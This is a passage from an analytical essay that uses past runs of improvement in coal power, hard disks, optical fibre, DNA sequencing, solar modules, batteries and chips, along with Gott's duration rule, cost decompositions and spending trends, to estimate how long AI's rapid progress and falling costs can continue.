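The task behind the sequencing cost figures also changed. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the figures from January 2008 onwards come from a new generation of machines and are based on sequencing with an existing human genome as a guide. Sequencing without such a guide would take more data. Part of the drop in cost in 2008 may therefore come from the easier task.

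| Measure | Run | Total gain | Since then | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of US electricity from coal | 1902–1970 (68 years) | 10-fold (3.3 halvings) | Reversed, up 58% by 2006 | Efficiency levelled off, then construction and fuel costs rose |
| Nuclear construction cost | 1950s to about 1970 | Rapid fall | Reversed in the US and France, but not in China | Changing rules and inefficient construction |
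| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 (58 years) | 25-fold (4.7 doublings) | Stopped | Fuel cost near the speed of sound |
| Hard-disk density | 1956–2003 (47 years) | 30 million-fold (25 doublings) | Slowed to about 15% a year | Small grains lose their magnetisation |
| Capacity of one optical fibre | 1977–2016 (39 years) | 1.6 million-fold (21 doublings) | Slowed | Shannon limit |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | 2001–2015 (14 years) | About 95,000-fold (17 halvings) | Paused, then resumed | Weak competition |

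The number of years one of these technologies improved, and the multiple by which it improved, are both poor guides to when another will slow. A forecast based on coal power's 68 years would have put the end of rapid growth in hard-disk density at 2024, about 20 years too late. One based on coal's 3.3 halvings would have put it around 1962, about 40 years too early. For DNA sequencing, the forecast based on years would have been further off. It would have put the slowdown in 2069, and the one based on halvings around 2006, while the actual slowdown came around 2015.

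### S-curves and successive designs

In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate of a single design shrinks as it nears its ceiling:

growth rate = k × (1 − P/L)

where P is current performance, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, the design still improves at 99% of its original rate. At 10% of the ceiling it improves at 90% of that rate, which is hard to tell from no slowdown at all, yet at most 3.3 doublings remain. A technology that started at 44% a year would need only six more years to reach half the ceiling, where its growth rate has halved. Data from the early part of an S-curve therefore contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

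Kressel, in a paper published by the OECD, writes that established lines of innovation reach diminishing returns, and that unexpected innovations can then speed up progress again. Optical fibre went through several such changes. The fibres of 1977 let light take many paths, and by 1986 single-path fibres carried 76 times as much data. Optical amplifiers then made it practical to send many wavelengths through one fibre, and in the late 1990s commercial capacity doubled every year for about five years. Later systems used digital processing to pack more bits into each wavelength. Progress can look like one steady exponential if each new design is ready before the previous one levels off. How long this lasts depends more on whether the next design arrives in time than on the limits of the current one.

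### Whether a successor was in sight

In most of the six cases, engineers knew of a possible successor before the old design stalled, but the successor often came late or cost too much. Utilities were already building reactors when coal power stopped getting cheaper, and then reactors became more expensive too. Military jets had broken the sound barrier a decade before the Boeing 707.

The Computer History Museum's *2023* cites a paper that the engineer Mark Kryder presented in 2000 on hard disk recording beyond the old limit. Drives using heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) arrived 23 years later. According to Tom's Hardware, the manufacturer Seagate promised year after year from about 2016 that volume production would start the following year. But the part that focuses the heat was unreliable, the disk's coating did not stand up well to repeated heating, and too many drives were defective.

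The idea of sending light along parallel paths is almost as old as fibre. *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission over Field-Installed 12-Coupled-Core Fiber Cable* (2025) reports sending 389 trillion bits per second through a fibre with 12 cores. *Record-Breaking 1935.6 bit/s/Hz Spectral Efficiency in 19-Ring-Core Fiber Transmission* (2025) reports an estimated 25,240 trillion bits per second with 19 cores. But these designs need new cables, and Winzer notes that laying 1,000 kilometres of cable costs more than the equipment that transmits over it. Parallel paths also do little to lower the cost per bit unless they share components.

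Winzer also works out what a new kind of cable would have to do to improve on fibre as much as fibre improved on copper. It would have to carry 10,000 trillion bits per second from the start, with room to grow 10,000-fold. It would also have to run 2,500 kilometres without a repeater and be a tenth as thick and heavy as today's cable. No such cable is in sight, even in theory.

DNA sequencing is the only case here in which the successor arrived while the old method was still getting cheaper. The new machines went on sale in 2005, and NHGRI's data switched to them in 2008.

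Engineers also often knew about the limits in advance. *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications* analysed the limit for fibre around 2000, at the height of fibre's growth. But engineers could not predict when a successor would become cheaper than the old design. A list of promising research directions in AI is therefore weak evidence that its progress will continue without a break.

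### Estimating duration from age alone

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last without knowing anything about its causes. Suppose that a run of improvement has lasted T years, and that we are observing it at a random point in its life:

1. The fraction of the run that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.
2. If the run lasts at least t more years, its total length is at least T + t, so the fraction that has passed is at most T/(T + t).
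3. The chance of that is T/(T + t).

*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* recounts that Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life, in which case its remaining life would be between one-third of its age and three times its age, or between two and two-thirds and 24 years. The Wall fell 20 years later.

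For AI, the answer depends heavily on the year chosen as the start of the run. One possible start is 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Astral Codex Ten's forecast of about seven more years, which follows the same rule, counts from 2019. The price record for language models goes back to about 2021, while computation per dollar, one of the inputs to AI, has been improving since about 1940.

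| Assumed start | Age in 2026 | Chance of 10 more years | Chance of 20 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 86 years | 90% | 81% |
| 2012 | 14 years | 58% | 41% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 41% | 26% |
| 2021 | 5 years | 33% | 20% |

The rule's advantages are that it needs no theory of what drives progress and that it guards against overconfidence in either direction. Gott's 95% range for the remaining time runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. If AI's run began in 2012, the range for its end is between four months and 546 years from now. That is too wide for planning, but it accurately reflects how little can be inferred from age alone.

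The physicist Carlton Caves rejects the rule as a general method, and repeated his objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He argues that a forecast must combine a thing's age with whatever else is known about how long such things last. For example, the rule gives a woman of 80 an even chance of reaching 160.

The choice of 2026 as the year to ask about AI wasn't random either. People ask how long a run of progress will last once it has become impressive, which may be late in the run. They also tend to date its start from when progress took off, which makes it seem more recent than it is. These two biases push estimates of the time remaining in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

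The idea that things last about as long again as they already have can refer to the median or the average remaining time. Gott's rule uses the median, so a run has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives what follows if the average remaining time is proportional to age, a pattern called Lindy's law. If that average equals the present age, the chance of lasting t more years is the square of the chance under Gott's rule. The chance that AI improves for 20 more years then falls from 41% to 17% if the improvement began in 2012, and from 20% to 4% if it began in 2021.

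Age may also be irrelevant to how much longer a run of improvement will last. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds that for even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and cattle, a species' chance of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. If runs of improvement behaved the same way, with the 4% yearly risk of ending from the earlier example, AI would have a 44% chance of improving for 20 more years, whenever its run began. If a run ends at a physical ceiling, greater age makes it likely to end sooner, because an older run has used up more of the available improvement.

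The rule doesn't account for known technical obstacles. In 2000, the storage density of hard disks had been rising for 44 years, so the rule gave an 81% chance of at least ten more. Growth slowed within the decade because of a limit that engineers were already trying to get around.

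## Engineering studies of what lowered costs and where the limits lie

Engineers can examine a product's parts, find out which became cheaper and why, and compare each part with the limits set by physics and raw materials. This provides information about how the product works, which a technology's price record and age do not. MIT researchers have used this approach to trace why solar modules and lithium-ion cells became cheaper.

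### Dividing a price fall among its causes

Several things usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each one lowered costs. Suppose a solar module contains $100 worth of silicon. Engineers halve the amount used, and the price per kilogram also halves, so the silicon now costs $25. Either change alone would have saved $50, but together they saved only $75.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, deal with such overlaps by starting from an equation for the cost. In simplified form, it is

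cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × yield)

where yield is the share of output that is not defective. They then calculate what each variable contributed:

1. For each part of the cost, they take the logarithmic mean of its values at the start and the end, which is the difference between the two divided by the logarithm of their ratio. For $100 and $25, this is 75 ÷ ln 4, or $54.10.
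2. They multiply it by the logarithm of the factor by which the variable changed the cost. A halving gives 54.10 × ln 2, or $37.50.
3. They add up the results for every part of the cost that the variable affects.

Each of the two halvings gets $37.50, and the sum is the $75 that the changes really saved.

The efficiency of solar modules, the share of sunlight's energy they turn into electricity, rose from 8% in 1980 to 13% in 2001. Higher efficiency lowers all three parts of the cost per watt. The logarithmic means of those parts were $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94, and multiplying their sum by ln(13/8) gives about $6. The cost per watt fell by $25 over those years, so efficiency accounts for 24% of the fall.

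### Solar modules, 1980 to 2012

Kavlak and colleagues put the cost of a solar module at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars.

| Cause | Change from 1980 to 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | – | 22% | 14% |
| Cheaper silicon | $126 to $26 per kilogram | 18% | 3% |
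| Less silicon per wafer area | Wafers 500 to 180 micrometres thick, with less waste | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 90 to 243 square centimetres | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 1 to 1,000 megawatts a year | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | – | −5% | 4% |

Higher efficiency was the largest cause over the whole period, at 23%. But $25 of the $28 fall in cost came before 2001, so the overall shares mostly describe the first 21 years. Percentage declines matter more for a run of improvement, and by that measure the cost fell faster after 2001, by about 11% a year compared with 9% before. Weighting each period by the logarithm of its fall in cost puts larger factories and higher efficiency equal, at about 19% each.

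No single cause dominated the fall in solar module costs, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest this may explain why it was fairly steady. Savings from cheaper silicon had largely run out by 2001, but factories then grew 75-fold.

They also sort the causes by type of activity. Research and development, meaning work in a laboratory or on an experimental production line, accounts for 59% of the fall in cost. Larger scale accounts for 22%, and learning from routine production for only 7%. The sorting involves judgement, because laboratory work and routine production may both have contributed to an improvement such as a thinner wafer. Still, "experience curve" is a rather misleading name for Wright's law when routine production accounts for so little of the fall.

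Growth in production also paid for private research and made large factories worthwhile. If companies did half of the research, policies that expanded the market, such as subsidies for solar power, account for about 60% of the fall in cost. An equation like this shows which variables changed, but not whether anyone would have changed them without those policies.

### Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s to early 2010s

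Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, apply the method to the 18650 cell, a standard cylinder somewhat larger than an AA battery. They estimate that the cost of a typical cell fell from about $810 per kilowatt-hour in 1995–2000 to about $210 in 2010–2015, in 2018 dollars.

Manufacturers fitted more charge into the same can, which accounted for 38% of the fall in cost, more than any other cause. A cell's capacity rose from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours because its cathode, or positive electrode, held about 40% more active material by weight and each gram stored almost 30% more charge. This spread the costs of the can, the labour and the factory over nearly twice as much storage.

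Work that raised energy density produced 48% of the fall in cost, even though density rose more slowly than price fell. Cheaper materials contributed another 39%, including 18% from cathode materials. Larger factories and other savings in production contributed 14%, though the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 26%.

Ziegler and colleagues attribute 54% of the fall in battery costs to research and development, 30% to scale and 2% to learning from routine production, and leave the rest unassigned. Chemistry and materials science make up more than 90% of the research share. Ziegler told MIT News that research remained the biggest contributor after batteries were on sale, when some analysts had expected it to matter less.

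The comparison ends in 2015 and leaves out the cheaper LFP cells, so it doesn't cover the switch to LFP or the overcapacity that lowered prices in 2025.

### Chips and the advantage of shrinking

A similar equation for chips is

cost per working transistor = cost of a processed wafer ÷ (wafer area × transistors per unit of area × yield)

Larger wafers lower costs because many manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200-millimetre one, but 300 millimetres has been the standard since the early 2000s. Yield, the share of chips good enough to sell, cannot exceed 100%, so a factory with a yield of 50% can at most double its output by raising it. Shrinking the components on a chip was the only method that offered the same gain repeatedly.

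Varun Sivaram, a former solar researcher, rejects the comparison with chips because of this difference. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies*, he writes that smaller transistors were also faster, lighter and used less power, while a given area of chip cost about the same to make. Over half a century, the computing power of a chip of fixed size rose more than a billionfold, while the output of a solar panel of fixed size only doubled. He attributes the falling cost of solar panels and batteries to larger factories, automation and less waste, and says the products themselves barely changed.

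Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* quotes the physicist Fred Schlachter, who argues that big gains in battery capacity require a different chemistry. He reasons that electrons take up no space on a chip, so engineers could keep shrinking the features around them, but the ions that carry charge in a battery are large, and chemical reactions fix the voltage.

The cost studies support only part of this. Solar panels improved far less as devices than chips did, and factory size was the main cause of cheaper modules after 2001. But research contributed more than half of the fall in cost for both solar modules and batteries. Some of that research concerned manufacturing, such as better saws for cutting wafers, which Sivaram might count as support for his view. Schlachter's point also needs qualifying, because more than half of the gain in the 18650 cell's capacity came from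 packing in more material, though the space inside the can limits that too.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on causes, is that the trends have the same mathematical form. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, plot transistors, solar cells, ethanol and coal plants on one chart, and Wright's law fits all four reasonably well. They stretched the four series to have similar slopes, so the chart can't be used to compare how fast the technologies improved. A shared form also doesn't imply that the trends will last equally long. The construction costs of coal plants, for example, doubled between 1970 and 1987.

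Sivaram accepts that progress plotted against time looks like progress plotted against production while production grows exponentially. But he says, without giving figures, that when chip production levelled off around the end of the 1990s, transistors kept shrinking faster than the experience curve implied. If so, progress in chips depended less on sales than progress in solar did.

For AI, the main question in this dispute is whether one kind of change can keep improving everything at once, as shrinking transistors did for chips, or whether progress must come from many separate savings. Solar modules show that separate savings can also continue for decades.

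### Why connected parts slow improvement

McNerney and colleagues also offer a theory of why costs follow Wright's law at all, and why some technologies improve faster than others. They imagine a product with many parts, each with its own cost. Improvement happens by trial and error:

1. An engineer picks a part at random and changes it.
2. The change also alters the costs of the other parts that depend on it. Counting the part itself, d parts get new costs, which the model draws at random.
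3. If the new costs of those d parts add up to less than the old ones, the engineer keeps the change. Otherwise everything stays as it was.

Suppose a single part has a cost between 0 and 1, and each attempt to improve it gives a new cost in that range, with every value equally likely. If the current cost is 0.5, half of all attempts lower it, but at 0.25 only a quarter do. Each success halves the cost on average, which doubles the wait for the next one.

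When d parts change together, a success is rarer because their combined cost has to fall. After many attempts (t), the cost follows

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. This is Wright's law with the number of attempts in place of cumulative production. With γ equal to 1, the formula gives these results:

| Parts that change together (d) | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts |
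|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 50% |
| 2 | 4-fold | 29% |
| 3 | 8-fold | 21% |
| 4 | 16-fold | 16% |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 7% |

When d is 3, the result is close to the learning rate of solar modules and batteries. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate, so a product with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each change affects the same small number of parts.

In real products, some parts have more connections than others. Engineers can make a part cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and the easiest of these options determines how fast its cost falls. The part whose easiest option is hardest eventually accounts for most of the cost and limits how fast the whole product gets cheaper. The product's cost falls steadily if there are many similar bottlenecks, but if there is only one, it stays flat for long periods and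 then drops suddenly. A long pause can therefore be normal for a product with a single bottleneck and doesn't necessarily mean that improvement has ended.

The theory leaves out engineers' ability to learn from earlier attempts and to redesign the product so that fewer parts depend on one another. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises it for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. McNerney and colleagues propose testing it by comparing engineers' charts of dependencies with measured learning rates, but γ is hard to measure separately.

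The model has no cost floor, because new costs can come arbitrarily close to zero. Improvement therefore never ends, but each further reduction takes more attempts. With d equal to 3, the cost halves every six years if total attempts double every two years. If the number of attempts per year stays constant, progress keeps slowing. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that progress will be easier to sustain if researchers can change the data, the training method or the chip without reworking the others.

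### Limits for solar cells and batteries

A solar cell with one light-absorbing layer lets light with too little energy pass through unused and turns any energy beyond what the material can use into heat. According to pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026), these losses limit a single layer to 33.7% efficiency. Silicon's limit is usually estimated at a little over 29% because it isn't the ideal material.

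Typical commercial silicon cells were 22% to 24% efficient a few years ago, according to Physics World's *Perovskite solar cells reach new milestones for stability and efficiency*. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* gives the manufacturer's record for a silicon-only cell as 28.13%, which is about 96% of silicon's limit.

Tandem cells add a layer of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs a different part of the spectrum, which raises the efficiency limit to about 43%. The best tandem cell had reached 35.5% by July 2026, and Longi's best tandem module 31.4%. Optics & Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells* reports that a cell with three layers has reached 30.02%. Christophe Ballif, one of the researchers behind it, says such cells could reach well above 40%. However, PV Tech's *SERIS claims record 26.4% efficiency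 with perovskite-organic tandem solar cell* notes that perovskites have not been stable enough for widespread sale.

Raising a module's efficiency from 24% to 43% would multiply its output by 1.8. That is almost as much as the gain from 1980 to 2012, but less than one doubling. If a module still cost the same to make, the price per watt would fall by 44%.

Efficiency has never been the main limit on price, though. If efficiency had stayed at 8% and everything else had improved as it did, a module would have cost about $2.05 per watt in 2012 instead of $1.08, which is still about a fourteenth of the 1980 cost. The other savings have limits as well. Yield was already 95% in 2012, and a module's glass, frame and metals cost money however large the factory is. Kavlak and colleagues calculated that if most variables improved by another 25%, yield reached 100% and factories grew tenfold, the cost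 would fall to 44% of its 2012 level, or about $0.48 per watt. Actual prices were well below that by 2022, so several variables must have improved by much more than 25%.

Some battery materials are also close to their limits. Most lithium-ion cells store lithium in a graphite anode, the negative electrode, which can hold at most one lithium atom for every six carbon atoms, or 0.372 ampere-hours per gram. The typical anode in the study by Ziegler and colleagues already stored 0.361 ampere-hours per gram in 2010–2015, 97% of the maximum. As Schlachter's argument implies, a large further gain in capacity would need a different material, such as silicon.

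Materials also set a cost floor. They made up about 80% of the cost of a cell in 2010–2015, so even free manufacturing would have lowered the total by only a fifth. The cathode alone cost about $71 per kilowatt-hour, yet whole LFP cells averaged $58 in 2026. The floor applied to cathodes containing nickel and cobalt, but manufacturers got below it by using iron and phosphate.

### The minimum energy of computation

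The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a small minimum amount of heat, whatever the chip's design. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gives the resulting limit at room temperature as about 350 billion billion erasures per joule.

Real chips will stop well short of this. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far the present kind of chip can go by adding up two costs:

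energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy to store a bit reliably. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes at least 30 switches and perhaps as many as 3,000. Charging the wires between transistors also takes energy, and their capacitance per unit length has hardly changed since 2007.

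Combining the plausible ranges gives a central estimate for the limit of 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to about 290 trillion 16-bit operations. That is 207 times the 1.4 trillion that NVIDIA's H100 performs per joule, or nearly eight doublings. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. If efficiency kept doubling every 1.57 years from the H100's release in 2022, as it did in NVIDIA's top chips up to 2025, it would reach the limit in about 2035. If it doubled every 2.7 years, the slower pace that Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, it would reach the limit in about 2044.

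Newer chips have not clearly come much closer to the estimated limit. By Sharma's figures, NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin chip performs about 25 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 1/190 of that limit. This is the manufacturer's peak figure and it counts skipped multiplications by zero, so the real gap is probably larger. Rubin uses roughly twice as much power as its predecessor, so it is not clearly more efficient per operation. It gains more from faster memory.

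Rubin's figure works out to 0.04 picojoules per operation, so the floor of 0.1 picojoules in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* can't apply to four-bit arithmetic. But the number of bits can be halved only twice more, from four to one.

The Landauer limit is much further away. Forethought assumes about ten erasures for each 8-bit operation and concludes that chips could improve by a factor of about 3 million. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) reports a gap of less than a millionfold. Getting near the limit would take a different kind of hardware. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond it, but would require redesigning the circuits.

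A nearer possibility is to move less data. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, about 500 times as much energy as a calculation with it. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) describes a proposal to build a language model's parameters into a chip's metal wiring, so that the chip never has to fetch them. The chip's designers predict that it would be about 1,000 times more energy-efficient than a GPU. But such a chip can run only one model, which is a serious problem while models go out of date within months.

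### What a cost floor for AI would consist of

The cost of an answer from an AI model has a similar structure to the cost of a solar module:

cost per answer = operations per answer × (hardware cost per operation + electricity cost per operation)

Staff, buildings and training the model add further costs, but a provider can spread much of these over more answers as use grows.

Hardware now accounts for more of the cost of computation than electricity does. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became free, computation would still cost about a tenth of what it does now. Reducing costs further would require cheaper electricity, more efficient chips or fewer operations per answer.

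*Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours for each token, or piece of a word, that a model writes. At the same electricity price, the power for a million tokens costs 1 to 20 cents. GPT-5.6 Luna's price for answering a hard science question is $0.0004. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens, electricity accounts for 2.5% to 50% of that price, so the price could fall by a factor of 2 to 40 before it reached the cost of electricity. At a tenfold fall per year, that would take about 4 to 19 months.

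Because of this floor, cheaper chips and thinner margins cannot keep AI's prices falling at the recent rate for long, though the floor itself can drop if energy per token falls. Better use of existing chips has a limit too. *Photons = Tokens* reports that groups of GPUs achieve only 45% to 55% of their theoretical speed, so perfect use would roughly double their output, much as perfect yield would in a chip factory. The number of operations per answer, which depends on algorithms, probably has the most room to fall.

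### Estimates of the headroom in algorithms and chips

Forethought's estimate of the room left in algorithms is about 12 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. It concerns the computation needed to train a model, and it starts from the human brain:

1. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning.
2. Forethought, writing in March 2025, assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train. If each were as useful as an operation in the brain, the brain would be 100,000 times more efficient, which is five orders of magnitude.
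3. The brain is not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. Forethought adds four to ten orders of magnitude for this.
4. The total is nine to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

Most of the total comes from the third step, which is also the hardest to check. The second step depends on an assumption about one model. If 10^27 operations were enough to match human learning, the midpoint would drop from 12 to 10 orders of magnitude. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the result is best read as an argument that the limit is far away rather than a measurement of it.

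For chips, Forethought expects about two orders of magnitude of improvement from the present kind of design and about six in total at the Landauer limit. The first figure comes from Ho and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result. Forethought adds another five orders of magnitude for making more chips and powering them with energy captured on Earth. More chips would allow larger models but would not by themselves reduce the computation or energy a given task needs.

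How long this headroom lasts depends on how quickly researchers use it up. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, 12 orders of magnitude would last about 25 years, and the full range of nine to 15 would last 19 to 31 years. If they became ten times as efficient every year, 12 orders of magnitude would last 12 years. Forethought also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any physical limit.

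## The research effort and spending that kept improvement going

How fast a technology uses up its remaining room for improvement depends on how much research goes into it and how much progress that research brings. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

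### How much research Moore's law needed

The finding rests on an identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If the growth rate stays the same while effort rises 18-fold, productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains how they measured effort:

1. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world.
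2. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went into semiconductors.
3. They divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree.

The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired, so a "researcher" here is a unit of spending that covers equipment as well as salaries. This number doubled about every ten years between 1971 and 2014.

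Density doubled about 21 times in the same period, if Moore's law held throughout, as they assume. Each doubling therefore took about 14% more research than the one before. If the difficulty of each doubling depends only on how many came before it, a research effort held at its 1971 level would have produced about ten doublings by 2014, and the tenth would have taken about seven years. Chips would have kept improving, but at an ever slower percentage rate.

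How much research rose depends on how companies' spending is counted. Weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives a factor of 8 instead of 18, and a version that gives conglomerates less weight gives 26. Counting only Intel gives 347, but in 1971 Intel was three years old and had 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so that figure mostly reflects the company's growth. Even with a factor of 8, each doubling of density took about 10% more research than the last.

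Larger research efforts may also be less efficient, because teams duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues try a version of their calculation in which effective effort grows only as spending to the power of 0.75. An 18-fold rise in spending then becomes a roughly ninefold rise in effective effort, which is still large. Missing data from the early years would also exaggerate the rise, though Bloom and colleagues took care to include companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild.

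A more serious problem is that the industry improved more than density. Some of the money went into reducing power use and, after clock speeds stopped rising, into multiple cores and specialised designs. Counting these would raise the measured output. But to cancel an 18-fold rise in effort, overall progress would have had to become 18 times faster, and none of the records for chips shows a speed-up close to that.

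Research productivity has also fallen by about 5% a year for crop yields, and by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the whole US economy. In chips it fell by 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it may have fallen so fast in chips because research effort grew so fast, which used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, AI companies may be using up their easier ideas much faster, because their spending grows several-fold a year.

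### Factories and the customers who paid for them

Factories became more expensive along with research. In a 2016 Economist article, *Double, double, toil and trouble*, Cross cites an estimate that a factory for the most advanced processors cost about $7 billion and would cost over $16 billion by the 5-nanometre generation. The higher figure was nearly a third of Intel's yearly revenue when the article appeared.

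A growing market had always covered such increases. Smaller transistors made chips better, more people bought them, and the extra sales paid for the next round of research and factories. Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2% higher than in 2011, which suggested that this cycle was ending. Linley Gwennap, an industry analyst, told Cross that Moore's law was over "from an economic standpoint".

Consolidation helped chipmakers afford more expensive factories for a while. About two dozen companies made leading-edge chips around 2000, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so now. If companies share the market equally, going from 24 to three gives each of them eight times as large a share, so the cost of a factory can rise eightfold on top of any growth in total sales. Going from three companies to one would allow only another factor of three. After that, factory costs could grow no faster than sales.

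AI then provided the new market that Gwennap could not see in 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that spending on AI chips grows by about 68% a year. This spending helps chips and AI improve together, but a fall in it would take away much of the money for better chips.

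### How governments and new markets kept solar and battery production growing

For most of their history, solar modules were too expensive for ordinary customers, so governments created much of the demand. After the 1973 oil crisis, the United States paid for research and bought modules for demonstration projects. Japan began subsidising rooftop systems in 1994. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed owners a price well above the market rate for 20 years. China later became the largest producer and the largest market. In their cost study, Kavlak and colleagues attribute about 60% of the fall in module costs to policies that expanded the market.

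Lithium-ion batteries depended less on subsidies at first, because makers of camcorders, phones and laptops would pay a high price for a light battery. Public money had helped earlier, though. The cathode material in the first cells came from research at the University of Oxford around 1980, and LFP came from the University of Texas in the 1990s. Subsidies became important with electric cars, which China supported from about 2010 to 2022. A 60 kilowatt-hour car battery stores as much energy as 4,000 phone batteries of 15 watt-hours, so even modest car sales could multiply production. Grid storage was the next source of demand.

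These successive markets kept production doubling. Once everyone who wants a product has one, manufacturers sell only replacements, and their sales can fall steeply. Solar capacity has doubled about every two and a quarter years, so roughly a quarter of the modules in use at any time are less than a year old. If modules last 30 years, only about 3% of them need replacing each year. Sales would drop by almost 90% if the market filled up suddenly. Growth will more likely slow over many years, but sales will still end up at the replacement level. With annual sales at 3% of past production, the next doubling of cumulative production takes about 30 years, and a 20% learning rate lowers the price by less than 1% a year.

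A new use can restart growth, as grid storage did for batteries, but only if the product is good enough for it.

### How long AI's inputs can keep growing

Research effort in chips grew by about 7% a year. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. More spending accounts for most of the growth in computation. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training computation by about 49% a year.

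A simple formula gives the time until spending reaches some ceiling:

years left = ln(ceiling ÷ present spending) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table holds world output constant at $120 trillion a year. The $1 billion for the largest training run and the $400 billion for all AI chips are assumed round numbers. The figure for Anthropic is Epoch AI's estimate of what the company currently spends on computing each year.

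| Spending | Present level | Growth per year | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion | 3.5-fold | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| All AI chips | $400 billion | 1.68-fold | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic's computing | $40 billion | 4-fold | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The answers barely depend on the starting figures. If the largest training run costs $10 billion instead of $1 billion, it reaches each ceiling 1.8 years sooner. At OpenAI's threefold annual growth, a company spending $40 billion would take 3.1 years to reach 1% and 5.2 years to reach 10%. If world output grows 3% a year, each of these times increases by less than six months. AI might make the economy grow much faster and so raise the ceiling, but output would have to multiply severalfold to delay reaching it by even a few years.

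The growth rates in the table also can't all continue together. Anthropic's spending would overtake the world's spending on AI chips in less than three years, even though part of Anthropic's spending goes on electricity and buildings. The computation used in the largest training run is growing twice as fast as the supply of new computing power. Either supply has to grow faster or these trends have to slow. Supply growth has slowed since 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold.

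Electricity may run short before money does. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* argues that electricity now limits AI more than chips do, because large data centres have to wait for grid connections, power lines and transformers. Epoch AI finds that companies can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, in roughly two years, and expects the growth trends to continue through 2030. So limited power looks more likely to delay growth than to stop it, at least this decade.

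Customers are also paying for more of the expansion. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Chip sales funded better chips in the same way, but that cycle ran much more slowly. Revenue is part of world output too, so it can't grow eightfold a year for long either.

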